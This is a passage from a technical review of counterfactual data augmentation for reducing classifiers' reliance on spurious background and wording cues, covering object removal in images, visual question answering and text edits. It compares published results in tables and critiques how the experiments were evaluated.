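| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.82 | 57.45 | 58.76 | 58.06 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.16 | 56.29 | 55.91 | 55.90 |
| Outlined ImageNet, CLIP | 79.05 | 80.05 | 80.62 | 79.84 |
| Outlined ImageNet, ViT | 79.05 | 76.94 | 74.89 | 79.44 |
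| Outlined ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 70.30 | 70.76 | 69.13 | 73.14 |

The attribution loss has the best average, 68.64%, compared with 67.64% for removing backgrounds and 67.35% for swapping them, but a control is best in three of the six rows. If fine-tuning alone were the only comparison, the gain of almost 15 points for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench would seem to come from the attribution loss, but both controls achieved the same gain without it.

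For the attribution loss, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.03 points for CLIP on the outlined ImageNet pictures to 1.80 for ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench. In the November version of SS-CA, most of the gains for ViT and ResNet-101 are smaller than 1.80 points. Chen and colleagues do not report how much their models vary between runs, so readers cannot tell whether these gains exceed chance. They had also not released their code when they published the revision, so other researchers could not easily measure this variation themselves.

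## What does a model learn when the object itself is removed?

SS-CA hides the regions a model relies on and trains it to give the same answer. Other methods remove the core feature, such as the whole swan, and train the model not to answer "swan" from the lake alone. This can make a model depend much less on backgrounds, but the result varies with what replaces the removed pixels. In several experiments, most of the gain came from something other than the removal.

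### Pictures without the object and pictures without the background

In their 2021 experiments, Chang and colleagues started from regions that people had marked as the object. If r is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, the altered picture is

(1 − r) · original + r · fill.

On ImageNet-9, they removed the whole rectangle around the object, because a hole with the object's outline would still reveal what had been there. They compared five fills:

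- mid-grey
- random noise, with both coarse and fine variation
- the region's own pixels in shuffled order
- tiles, made by repeating the largest rectangle of background that does not touch the object
- a background generated by an inpainting network.

The altered picture gets the label "not *y*". Chang and colleagues also tried a uniform target, reasoning that a model with no class for empty backgrounds should favour none of its classes. It worked poorly, though they give no figures. This is surprising because, in the two-cue model of the diseased scans, only the uniform target brings the background's weight to zero. The "not" loss may work better because it pushes harder against the shortcut, which the original pictures keep strengthening during training.

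Chang and colleagues also made companion pictures that keep the object and the label but change the background. They replaced the background with noise, shuffled its pixels, or used tiles from a picture of another class. A fourth version was adversarial, meaning that it changed each background pixel in whichever direction increased the model's loss. With both kinds of altered picture, the total loss is

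L = −ln p_y(original) − ln(1 − p_y(object removed)) − ln p_y.

Training on pictures without the object discourages the model from using the background, but it cannot teach the model what the object looks like. Pictures of the object on a meaningless background can teach this, because the object is the only thing left that predicts the label.

### Birds on the wrong background

For Waterbirds, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on 4,795 pictures. They tested it on 2,897 birds with matching backgrounds and 2,897 with reversed ones, where waterbirds appear on land and landbirds on water. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

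| Added training pictures | Matching backgrounds | Reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 76.1 |
| Object removed, generated fill | 95.2 | 85.6 |
| Object removed, grey | 96.0 | 81.9 |
| Object removed, tiles | 96.1 | 81.6 |
| Object removed, noise | 98.1 | 73.2 |
| Object removed, shuffled pixels | 98.1 | 71.7 |
| Background changed to noise | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Background changed adversarially | 98.2 | 69.3 |
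| Generated fill and noise backgrounds | 94.8 | 89.6 |
| The same, with an attribution penalty | 94.8 | 90.6 |

The attribution penalty discourages the model from being sensitive to pixels outside the marked object.

Replacing the bird with a generated fill raised accuracy on reversed backgrounds by 9.5 points, and the best combination raised it by 14.5. A model that ignored backgrounds should do about equally well on matching and reversed backgrounds. The accuracy gap between the two shrank from 22.3 points to 9.6 with the generated fill and 4.2 with the best combination, so the model still used the background a little. The "not" loss could have reversed the shortcut, but then accuracy would have been higher on reversed backgrounds than on matching ones.

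The best combination lost 3.6 points on matching backgrounds. It therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about a fifth of the birds have the wrong background, compared with 5% in the training data.

Replacing the bird with noise or shuffled pixels lowered accuracy on reversed backgrounds below the baseline. With two classes, "not waterbird" means "landbird", so the correct answer for an altered picture is usually the opposite of what its background suggests. A model that recognises the noise can learn to reverse the background shortcut when noise is present and keep it otherwise. This rule also rewards the model for recognising backgrounds more accurately, which could explain the drop. But a grey fill is just as easy to recognise, and it helped on average, though its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points over the three runs, compared with 0.3 for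 the generated fill.

### Nine classes and real camera traps

On ImageNet-9, changing the background helped more than removing the object.

| Added training pictures | Original | Same-class background | Random other class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 71.0 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Object removed, generated fill | 80.5 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Object removed, tiles | 81.9 | 58.8 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
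| Background shuffled | 83.5 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 53.3 |
| Generated fill and shuffled backgrounds | 81.2 | 71.5 | 58.2 | 54.2 |
| The same, with an attribution penalty | 81.9 | 72.5 | 58.0 | 55.5 |

With next-class backgrounds, removing the object and using the generated fill gained 2.5 points, while shuffling backgrounds gained 5.8. Doing both gained only 0.9 points more than shuffling alone, about as much as results varied between runs. Replacing the object with grey, noise or shuffled pixels gained between 0.9 and 1.8 points.

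Shuffled backgrounds improved accuracy on all four tests, even where the original background was in place. Chang and colleagues think this is because the added pictures give the model more examples of the objects. Accuracy alone therefore can't show how far a model has stopped using backgrounds. A more direct test puts the next class's background behind the same object and measures how much that class's probability rises. The rise was 10.1 percentage points without added pictures, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds, 7.4 with the object removed and 6.8 with the full combination. By this measure, removing the object did more to weaken the background shortcut, and shuffling the background mainly improved recognition of the object. But changing backgrounds does not always improve accuracy, as the mixed results in *Where Not to Learn* showed.

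Tiles were the only fill that hurt performance on ImageNet-9. They hardly changed accuracy on the original pictures but lowered it by 12.2 points on pictures with same-class backgrounds. Those pictures contain objects pasted onto new backgrounds, so they have visible seams, like tiled pictures. The model may have learned that seams mean "not *y*".

For a more realistic test, Chang and colleagues used camera-trap photographs of 15 classes of animals from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained on some locations and tested on new pictures from those locations and from others. Because some animals are much more common than others, they measured AUC instead of accuracy.

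At new locations, AUC was 70.2% without added pictures and between 68.9% and 70.8% with the object removed, depending on the fill. The standard deviations were between 1.5 and 2.8 points, so removal had no measurable effect there, but it raised AUC at familiar locations from 82.1% to between 83.8% and 86.2%. The best result at new locations was 74.0%, from combining tiles with the attribution penalty. The penalty alone reached 72.2%.

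The inpainting network was not trained on camera-trap pictures, which may have made its fills less convincing. The shift is also harder to correct than the one in Waterbirds, where only the pairing of birds and backgrounds changes. A new camera location probably also changes the lighting, the angle and the apparent size of the animals. Removing the animal from training pictures does not prepare a model for those changes.

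### Attribution on the object is weak evidence

Chang and colleagues checked whether models that focused more on the object were also more accurate when backgrounds changed. They used DeepLiftShap to compute attribution (saliency) maps and measured how well a pixel's attribution predicted whether the pixel belonged to the object. A perfect map would score 100%.

Across all the models they trained, the relationship was weak. This score accounted for 40% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-9 with next-class backgrounds, 16% of the variation in AUC at new camera locations, and only 8% of the variation in accuracy on Waterbirds with reversed backgrounds. On ImageNet-9 with original backgrounds, there was no positive relationship.

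On the reversed Waterbirds test, replacing the bird with a generated fill raised accuracy from 76.1% to 85.6%, while the attribution score hardly changed, from 48.8% to 48.4%. A strong attribution penalty raised the score to 57.7% but lowered accuracy to 72.4%. A model can therefore become more robust without its attribution map visibly improving, and a map that highlights the bird does not show that the model has stopped using the water.

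### Removing the evidence for an answer

In visual question answering, the shortcut is often in the wording of the question. A model can do fairly well by answering "2" whenever a question starts with "how many", whatever the picture shows. CSS, the 2020 method from Chen and colleagues, tries to make the model use the picture by training it to answer "not green" when the green tie is missing. SS-CA comes from a different group.

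The models in these experiments receive a picture as one vector for each detected object. CSS removes an object by leaving out its vector, so no fill is needed. But the objects' regions overlap, so the tie may still be visible in the region that contains the whole man. The 2021 extension, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering*, also removes any object whose region overlaps a selected one by at least 60%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. It also adds a contrastive loss, which makes the model's answers more similar for pictures and questions with the same correct answer, and less similar when an important object or word is missing.

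CSS can also remove words from the question. It keeps the words that show the type of question, such as "what color", and replaces the most influential of the other words with a mask token. Masking a single word worked best. When "tie" is masked in the question about the man's tie, the answer again becomes "not green". For each training example, CSS randomly chooses whether to alter the picture or the question.

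How much CSS helped depended strongly on the model Chen and colleagues added it to. The table shows percent accuracy on VQA-CP, where the typical answers differ between training and testing.

| Model | Without CSS | With CSS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68 | 41.16 | 1.48 |
| RUBi | 45.23 | 46.67 | 1.44 |
| PoE | 39.86 | 48.32 | 8.46 |
| LMH | 52.45 | 58.95 | 6.50 |

UpDn is an ordinary model. The other three add a second model that receives only the question, which shifts the main model's training toward questions that can't be answered from the wording alone. CSS therefore worked best when combined with some of the existing corrections for the shortcut, and helped the ordinary model little.

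Most of the gain for LMH came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 69.81% to 84.37%. Accuracy rose from 44.46% to 49.42% on questions about numbers and from 45.54% to 48.21% on all others. The published accuracies imply that yes/no questions make up about 29% of the test, so they account for about 4.2 points of the 6.5-point overall gain.

Chen and colleagues also report that CSS makes the model rely on more relevant objects. They measured relevance by how close in meaning an object's name is to the nouns in the question and answer. The average score of the most influential object rose from 29.67% to 33.43%. But CSS uses the same measure to decide which objects it may remove, so the test favours it. Removing objects alone raised the score only to 30.24%, and most of the increase came when CSS also removed words.

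### What later work found about gains on VQA-CP

A model can score well on VQA-CP without using the picture. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, point out that answers common in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. They wrote a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favouring answers rare in training for that type of question. It got 83.25% of yes/no questions and 49.30% of number questions right, almost exactly the scores of LMH with CSS.

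This makes the yes/no and number scores poor evidence that a model uses the right objects. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods by the other questions, where CSS gained 2.67 points with LMH and 1.57 with UpDn. The result does not prove that CSS taught the model to reverse the training answers, since the program got only 0.02% of those other questions right, compared with 48.21% for LMH with CSS.

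They also tested a method that removes all the visual evidence without selecting any objects. It pairs each question with a random picture and trains the model to give the correct answer a low score. With a strong version of this loss, an ordinary model's accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 38.82% to 55.37%. Its accuracy on questions held out from the training data fell from 64.73% to 54.24%, so much of the improvement came from trading accuracy on one distribution for accuracy on the other. A weaker version raised accuracy by 2.04 points on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, similar to the gains from CSS.

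The usual measure of in-distribution accuracy doesn't capture this trade-off. Chen and colleagues, like most others, trained a second model on VQA v2, a dataset with more balanced answers, and tested it there. Adding CSS lowered LMH's accuracy from 61.64% to 59.91%. That drop doesn't measure how much accuracy the model trained on VQA-CP lost on questions like those it was trained on.

Choosing settings by their test results is another problem. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020), Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel masked image regions that people had looked at to answer a question. They selected their models on 8,000 held-out training questions and warned that selecting on the test set can favour a model that answers yes or no at random. Chen and colleagues compared CSS's settings, such as the number of masked words, by accuracy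 on the VQA-CP test set.

Another possibility is that it hardly matters which objects the training singles out. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studied two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to rely on the regions people consider important. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
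|---|---|---|
| Those people consider important | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Those people consider unimportant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |

Without either method, the model reached 40.1% accuracy, so both methods added eight or nine points, even when they directed the model to the wrong regions. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and added a loss that pushed the score of every answer towards zero on a fixed 1% of the training examples, and accuracy reached 48.9%. They conclude that these methods work by making the model forget the typical training answers.

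This finding may apply to CSS, since its target is also zero for every answer when the model can find all the correct answers from the selected objects alone. Some of its gain could therefore come from lowering the scores of all answers, whichever objects are missing. But neither study tested CSS, and Chen and colleagues have some evidence that the selection matters. Accuracy gradually fell as they widened the pool CSS chose from to include less relevant objects. They did not report a version that removes random objects.

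### Copying the features of a pre-trained model

In 2023, Xiao and colleagues compared targeted and random removal while trying to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet without losing its robustness to other kinds of pictures. Their method divides each picture into patches and scores them using a class activation map from the model being trained. It treats patches that score above a threshold as the object and the rest as context. It then masks the object, the context or, as a control, a random selection of patches.

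They also compared three ways to handle the masked patches: having the model skip them, filling them from the same positions in one other picture, and filling each one from a different picture.

The altered pictures need no labels, because the model is trained to match the features that the original CLIP encoder, acting as the teacher, extracts from them. If part of a swan is still visible, those features reflect whatever the encoder detects of it, so nobody has to decide whether "swan" is still correct. In the loss given earlier, Xiao and colleagues set β, the weight of this feature matching, to 30.

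Xiao and colleagues chose settings using held-out ImageNet pictures and used five shifted test sets only for evaluation. Two were ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The other three were ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals; ObjectNet, which shows objects from new viewpoints and on new backgrounds; and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that earlier models misclassified. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average of the five shifted sets in the last column.

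| Masked patches and fill | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 63.4 | 55.9 | 69.3 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 31.4 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no teacher | 75.9 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 20.0 | 44.2 |
| Teacher, unaltered pictures | 76.9 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 29.8 | 51.3 |
| Random, skipped | 77.5 | 66.9 | 66.4 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 30.8 | 51.2 |
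| Context, skipped | 77.8 | 67.4 | 66.7 | 45.6 | 45.9 | 30.0 | 51.1 |
| Object, skipped | 77.7 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 51.9 |
| Random, one picture | 77.6 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 33.4 | 52.7 |
| Context, one picture | 77.2 | 66.9 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 |
| Object, one picture | 77.5 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 46.9 | 48.0 | 33.8 | 53.1 |
| Random, several pictures | 78.0 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 46.1 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 51.9 |
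| Context, several pictures | 78.2 | 67.4 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 45.9 | 30.0 | 51.1 |
| Object, several pictures | 77.9 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 46.6 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 52.6 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from the teacher. Copying the teacher's features on unaltered pictures raised the average from 44.2% to 51.3%, which accounts for 7.1 of the best version's 8.9-point gain. Masking the object and filling the gaps from one other picture added the remaining 1.8 points.

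Masking the object gave the highest average with every fill, but its lead over random masking was only 0.4 to 0.7 points. On ObjectNet, the test set most relevant to background shortcuts, the lead was 0.2 points when the fill was patches from one other picture. These figures are averages over three runs, reported without the variation between runs. The consistent order suggests that masking the object rather than masking at random has a real but small benefit.

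The gain on ImageNet-R came mainly from recovering robustness that CLIP loses in ordinary fine-tuning. The best version scored 12.7 points above ordinary fine-tuning but only 0.4 above CLIP before fine-tuning. This makes it more likely that part of SS-CA's 18-point gain was also a recovery, although the two studies used different training set-ups.

### Why masking the object helped most

Xiao and colleagues attribute the advantage of masking the object to disagreement between the two encoders, the teacher and the model being fine-tuned. The teacher's features correct the model only when the two encoders' features differ. Suppose fine-tuning has taught the model to associate a butterfly with flowers. When the butterfly is masked, the flowers may still lead the model to produce features typical of a butterfly, while the teacher should not produce them. The loss then weakens the association.

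If the flowers are missing and the butterfly is visible, both encoders may recognise the butterfly, so there is little to correct. New patches help only if they suggest another class strongly enough to mislead the model. Since the method picks patches regardless of their content, many will probably show sky or grass that misleads neither encoder.

Patches from another picture also help when the object is masked, because the masks leave much of the object uncovered. Xiao and colleagues compared the masks with outlines from a segmentation model for pictures of dogs, cats and birds. At a threshold of 0.5, the masks covered 33% of the object and 15% of the picture. At 0.3, the lowest threshold in the main comparison, they covered 65% of the object and 39% of the picture. The teacher may recognise a butterfly from the part that remains, and patches from another picture make this harder.

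The scores fit this explanation, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure how often the two encoders disagreed on each kind of altered picture. The incomplete masks allow another explanation. A model that must match the teacher's features from a third of a butterfly may learn to use more parts of the butterfly, which would improve robustness even without a background shortcut.

WiSE-FT, a simpler method that doesn't use altered pictures, came close to the same result. It averages the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning, and reached an average of 52.4% on the shifted sets, compared with 53.1% for the best masked version. With a CLIP model that divides pictures into smaller patches, the figures were 63.0% and 63.3%. With both models, WiSE-FT did slightly better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, while masking did better on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, by 1.7 and 1.9 points with the larger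 patches. Masking may be more useful for photographs of objects in unusual settings than for drawings.

Xiao and colleagues also note that the teacher's features may not correct the final classification layer, which can still give weight to spurious features that the encoder detects.

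## How has the method fared on text?

Deleting the decisive words from "a dull and predictable film" leaves "a and film", which is ungrammatical and expresses no opinion. Most methods for text therefore replace the decisive words so that the text supports the opposite label, for example by changing the phrase to "a gripping and original film" and the label from negative to positive. Such an edit removes evidence for one label and adds evidence for another, so a gain from editing does not show that removal alone would work. Few experiments have tested removal by itself.

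### Deleting words without replacing them

The most detailed experiment on pure removal deleted the words that mattered least. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, measured a word's importance as

f(y | x) − f(y | x without the word),

where f is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction y. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, measures the rest again, and continues for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words are a sufficient set in Carter and colleagues' sense, so this is the reverse of searching for a removal set.

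"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" removed words from a model's input for as long as its prediction stayed the same. It shortened the questions in SQuAD, where a model answers by selecting words from a passage, and in VQA, where the questions are about images. In SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, it shortened the hypotheses. The shortened texts averaged only 2.3 words in SQuAD, 1.5 in SNLI and 2.3 in VQA. When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 78% to 91%.

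People could not do the same. The table shows their accuracy in percent or, for SQuAD, their F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers.

| Task | Full text | Reduced text | Reduced text after fine-tuning the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
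| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for being certain about complete examples and never teaches it to be unsure about fragments. They therefore fine-tuned the models to maximise

Σ ln f(y | x) + λ · Σ H(reduced x),

where H is the entropy of the model's output. Entropy is highest when all answers are equally likely, so this has the same goal as the uniform target for altered examples.

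Accuracy on complete examples hardly changed, going from 77.4% to 78.0% on SQuAD and from 61.6% to 61.5% on VQA, and staying at 85.7% on SNLI. The fine-tuned models needed more words to keep their predictions, averaging 5.0 on SQuAD, 2.2 on SNLI and 2.9 on VQA. After fine-tuning, the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?".

Feng and colleagues also ran a random control, which is missing for SS-CA. Fine-tuning on texts shortened to the same lengths by random deletion improved neither accuracy nor the number of words needed, so the choice of words mattered. But they did not measure out-of-distribution accuracy. Their results show that the models became less confident about fragments, but not that they relied less on shortcuts.

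Kaushik and colleagues deleted the words in original film reviews that crowd workers had changed to reverse the sentiment, then trained models on the remaining text with the original labels. When tested on complete reviews, a linear classifier reached 57.8% accuracy and a recurrent network 60.2%, compared with 80.0% and 79.3% when trained on complete reviews. BERT reached 49.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

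The shortened reviews were compatible with either sentiment, so the simpler models must have learned from spurious features to score above chance. For example, "romantic" was associated with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Keeping the label "diseased" on a scan with the lesion hidden carries the same danger. However, the experiment did not test augmentation, because the training data did not include the complete reviews.

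### What human edits achieved

The main experiment by Kaushik and colleagues compared two training sets of about 3,400 film reviews each. One contained only original reviews, and the other half as many originals, each paired with a rewritten version. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the set of originals and then for the set with rewrites.

| Model | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
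|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 85.1 → 83.7 | 54.3 → 87.3 | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.4 → 86.1 | 48.2 → 91.2 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| Recurrent network | 80.4 → 81.5 | 59.6 → 92.0 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| ELMo | 82.4 → 85.0 | 61.1 → 92.0 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BERT | 90.2 → 88.5 | 86.1 → 95.1 | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

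The large gains on rewritten reviews arose partly because the models had already seen similar edits in training, as crowd workers edited the training and test reviews under the same instructions. BERT could tell original from rewritten reviews with 77.3% accuracy, so the edits left recognisable traces. Accuracy also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, which is better evidence because nobody had edited those texts.

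People also disagree about which words are decisive. Two workers edited each review, and Kaushik and colleagues found that, on average, both had changed 25.5% of the positions that either had changed. This overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. A review can therefore have several small sets of words whose replacement reverses its meaning.

The method did less well on natural language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used Kaushik and colleagues' edited version of SNLI, which has 1,700 original sentence pairs and 6,600 edited ones. They trained RoBERTa on these 8,300 pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone. They tested each model on MNLI, which covers the same task with more varied texts.

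The edited set was better than the originals alone but no better than the ordinary set of the same size. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, as Huang and colleagues assume, the edits offer no clear advantage as training data. The edited set was also less varied, because each edit repeats most of its original. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

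On one test, training with the edits produced a worse model than training on the originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the hypothesis's truth. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation words and the label "contradiction". Kaushik and colleagues' word counts support this, since "no" was among the ten words that workers inserted most often when they changed a hypothesis from entailment to contradiction. The result also fits Joshi and He's point that edits teach a model only about the features that editors change.

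### Searching for groups of decisive words

Automatic methods avoid the cost of human editing, but they can easily miss part of the evidence for a label. In "a interesting and important film", replacing only "interesting" with "boring" produces a mixed review that doesn't clearly deserve a negative label. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for groups of up to three words.

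They first rank words by their average attribution across the training data and keep the top 20% as candidates. For each text, they replace each candidate with its antonym and measure how much the model's output probabilities change. They keep the two words with the largest effect, try adding each remaining candidate to each of them, then repeat the step with the two best pairs. With ten candidates, this search tests at most 44 groups of words, while testing every group of up to three would require 175.

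The search can miss two words that matter only together, as greedy removal did with the swan's head and neck. Substituting antonyms reduces this risk, because "boring" adds negative evidence even while "important" remains. If a word has no antonym, Song and colleagues replace it with a mask token, so their altered examples include both edits and pure removals.

The model learns to represent the altered examples differently from the original text, rather than training on them with the opposite label. It also learns similar representations for the original and a copy with less important words masked. It trains on three altered examples per text and learns how much weight to give each, which limits the harm from a failed edit.

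Song and colleagues trained BERT on each of 12 datasets for sentiment or toxic language and tested it on that dataset and three related ones. The table shows averages of their published accuracies, in percent.

| Training method | Same dataset | Related datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.8 | 78.5 |
| Antonyms for single words, with the opposite label | 87.8 | 80.0 |
| Contrastive training with changes to single words | 87.5 | 80.6 |
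| Contrastive training with word groups | 88.1 | 82.5 |

The gain of four points on related datasets is encouraging, and accuracy fell when the researchers used single words in their method. But they compared settings, such as the number of word groups, by accuracy on those same related datasets, which favours their method. They also chose each model by its score on the test set of the dataset it was trained on.

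### Masking a rationale and refilling it

Another approach trains a model to select the words. A rationale model has a selector that picks part of the text, called the rationale, and a classifier that receives only that part. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) masks the rationale and uses a second model, T5, to fill the gaps. T5 has learned to restore missing words when given the correct label, so giving it the opposite label produces an edited text.

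The CREST paper compares its method with MiCE, an earlier method that masks the words with the largest gradients and can search for the smallest edit that changes the prediction. In the table, validity is the percentage of edited film reviews that a separate classifier assigns to the intended label. Edit distance measures how far the edited review is from the original.

| Edits | Validity | Edit distance |
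|---|---|---|
| Human | 93.4 | 0.14 |
| MiCE, smallest edit | 72.1 | 0.20 |
| MiCE, 30% of words masked | 76.8 | 0.39 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.2 | 0.65 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.8 | 0.33 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.2 | 0.66 |

Treviso and colleagues conclude that strict minimality lowers the quality of edits. This holds for the two automatic methods, MiCE and CREST, but the human edits were both the smallest and the most valid. CREST's edits were nearly as valid as the human ones when a classifier scored them, but people who rated samples found the human edits more valid and natural than CREST's, and CREST's better than MiCE's.

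Treviso and colleagues trained with CREST edits in which 30% of the words were masked. Across four sentiment datasets from other sources, average accuracy was 82.7% without edits and 83.2% with either human or CREST edits. It reached 83.6% with an additional loss that trains the selector to pick the masked words in the original and the new words in the edited text. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs.

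Discarding edits that CREST's own classifier did not assign to the intended label raised validity from 75.8% to 86.4%. But adding only the remaining edits to the training data gave an average accuracy of 82.3%, slightly lower than training with no edits. The difference may be due to chance, but such a filter keeps the edits that a model already classifies as intended, and training on them may help less.

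On natural language inference, accuracy with the additional loss rose from 73.7% to 75.5% on a harder part of SNLI but fell from 71.1% to 67.0% on the human-edited pairs. Simply adding the CREST edits to the training data gave 71.6% on those pairs.

### Repeating the cycle

A rationale model can select the wrong words, and its edits then contain errors. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, use each round of edits to train a better selector for the next. They work with whole sentences, because swapping sentences between reviews usually leaves readable text:

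1. Train a rationale model to select one sentence from each review and predict the label from it.
2. Replace that sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label, and reverse the label of the altered review. The replacements come from the 10% of reviews in each class that the model classified correctly with the most confidence.
3. Train a new rationale model on a mixture of original and altered reviews.
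4. Use the new model to select sentences in the original reviews again, and repeat until further training brings no improvement.

The errors can decrease because even imperfect edits weaken the spurious feature more than the core one. Suppose the label is a beer's smell rating. The sentence about smell agrees with the label in 90% of reviews, and the sentence about taste agrees with it in 85%, since people who like the smell often like the taste. In a simulation with these figures and only 35 reviews, Plyler and Chi start with a model that picks the wrong sentence 27% of the time.

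When the model correctly replaces the smell sentence, the label changes but the taste sentence stays. Taste then agrees with the label in 85% of the originals and 15% of the altered reviews, or 50% overall, while smell still agrees in 90%. If the model replaces the taste sentence by mistake, smell falls to 50% and taste stays at 85%. In a simple version of the calculation, where each replacement is about the same aspect as the sentence it replaces, overall agreement becomes

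smell: 0.73 · 90% + 0.27 · 50% = 79%

taste: 0.73 · 50% + 0.27 · 85% = 59%.

Smell's lead has grown from 5 points to about 20. With 35 reviews, the next model would pick taste only about 3% of the time, so its edits would widen the lead further. But if the first model picked taste more than about 55% of the time, the same process would favour taste instead.

Some mistakes do less harm. If the model removes the sentence about taste but inserts one about smell, the review may then say that the beer smells both great and terrible. The review contradicts itself, but it doesn't teach the model that taste changes with the label. Plyler and Chi take replacements only from confident, correct predictions, partly because those replacements are more likely to be about the right aspect.

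The table gives precision, the percentage of cases in which the selected sentence was one that people had marked as relevant. The figures are averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation after the final round.

| Reviews and aspect | No edits | One round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 47.5 | 62.9 | 66.6 ± 17.5 |
| Beer, smell | 56.0 | 77.8 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| Beer, feel in the mouth | 23.1 | 24.7 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
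| Hotel, location | 71.0 | 84.7 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| Hotel, service | 66.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 55.8 | 53.9 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |
| Generated headphone reviews, connectivity | 50.3 | 57.9 | 63.2 ± 5.2 |
| Generated restaurant reviews, food | 54.6 | 51.5 | 57.4 ± 17.2 |

Average precision was highest after the final round in every row, and the process took at most five rounds. The gains for smell and location are clear, while those for cleanliness and food are much smaller than the variation between runs. In one of the three runs on restaurant reviews, the process settled on an aspect other than food, which fits the prediction that it can reinforce a wrong choice.

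Plyler and Chi did not report accuracy on shifted data, and higher precision does not necessarily improve it. Their argument also depends on the core feature predicting the label better than any spurious one. If taste had predicted the smell rating better than smell did, repeating the cycle would probably have strengthened the model's reliance on taste.

### Do edits have to be minimal?

Small edits keep most of the text the same, which helps isolate the features that change the label. But they also produce repetitive data, and automatic edits often fail to change the meaning. In an example from *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), an automatic method replaced "Unfortunately" with "Fortunately" at the start of a positive comment about a computer game, but the comment remained positive.

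Their alternative rewrites most of the sentence but keeps its topic. It extracts the main concepts, such as "film" and "talents", then has a language model trained only on text with the opposite sentiment write a new sentence that contains them. The new sentence starts with either the first word of the original or, in a version that stays closer to it, the original's longest neutral opening.

Howard and colleagues added 2,203 altered sentences of each kind to 8,173 original ones and trained RoBERTa 30 times. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The "expert edits" are film reviews that specialists changed by hand to test models. The edit distances come from the full sets of altered sentences.

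| Added sentences | Edit distance | Film reviews | Expert edits | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.22 | 86.85 | 77.94 | 94.71 | 90.35 |
| Decisive words removed or replaced automatically | 8 | 91.68 | 86.69 | 77.03 | 93.22 | 90.02 |
| Automatic antonyms | 13 | 92.66 | 89.41 | 77.62 | 94.23 | 90.98 |
| Minimal human edits | 20 | 93.09 | 92.81 | 80.30 | 94.52 | 91.87 |
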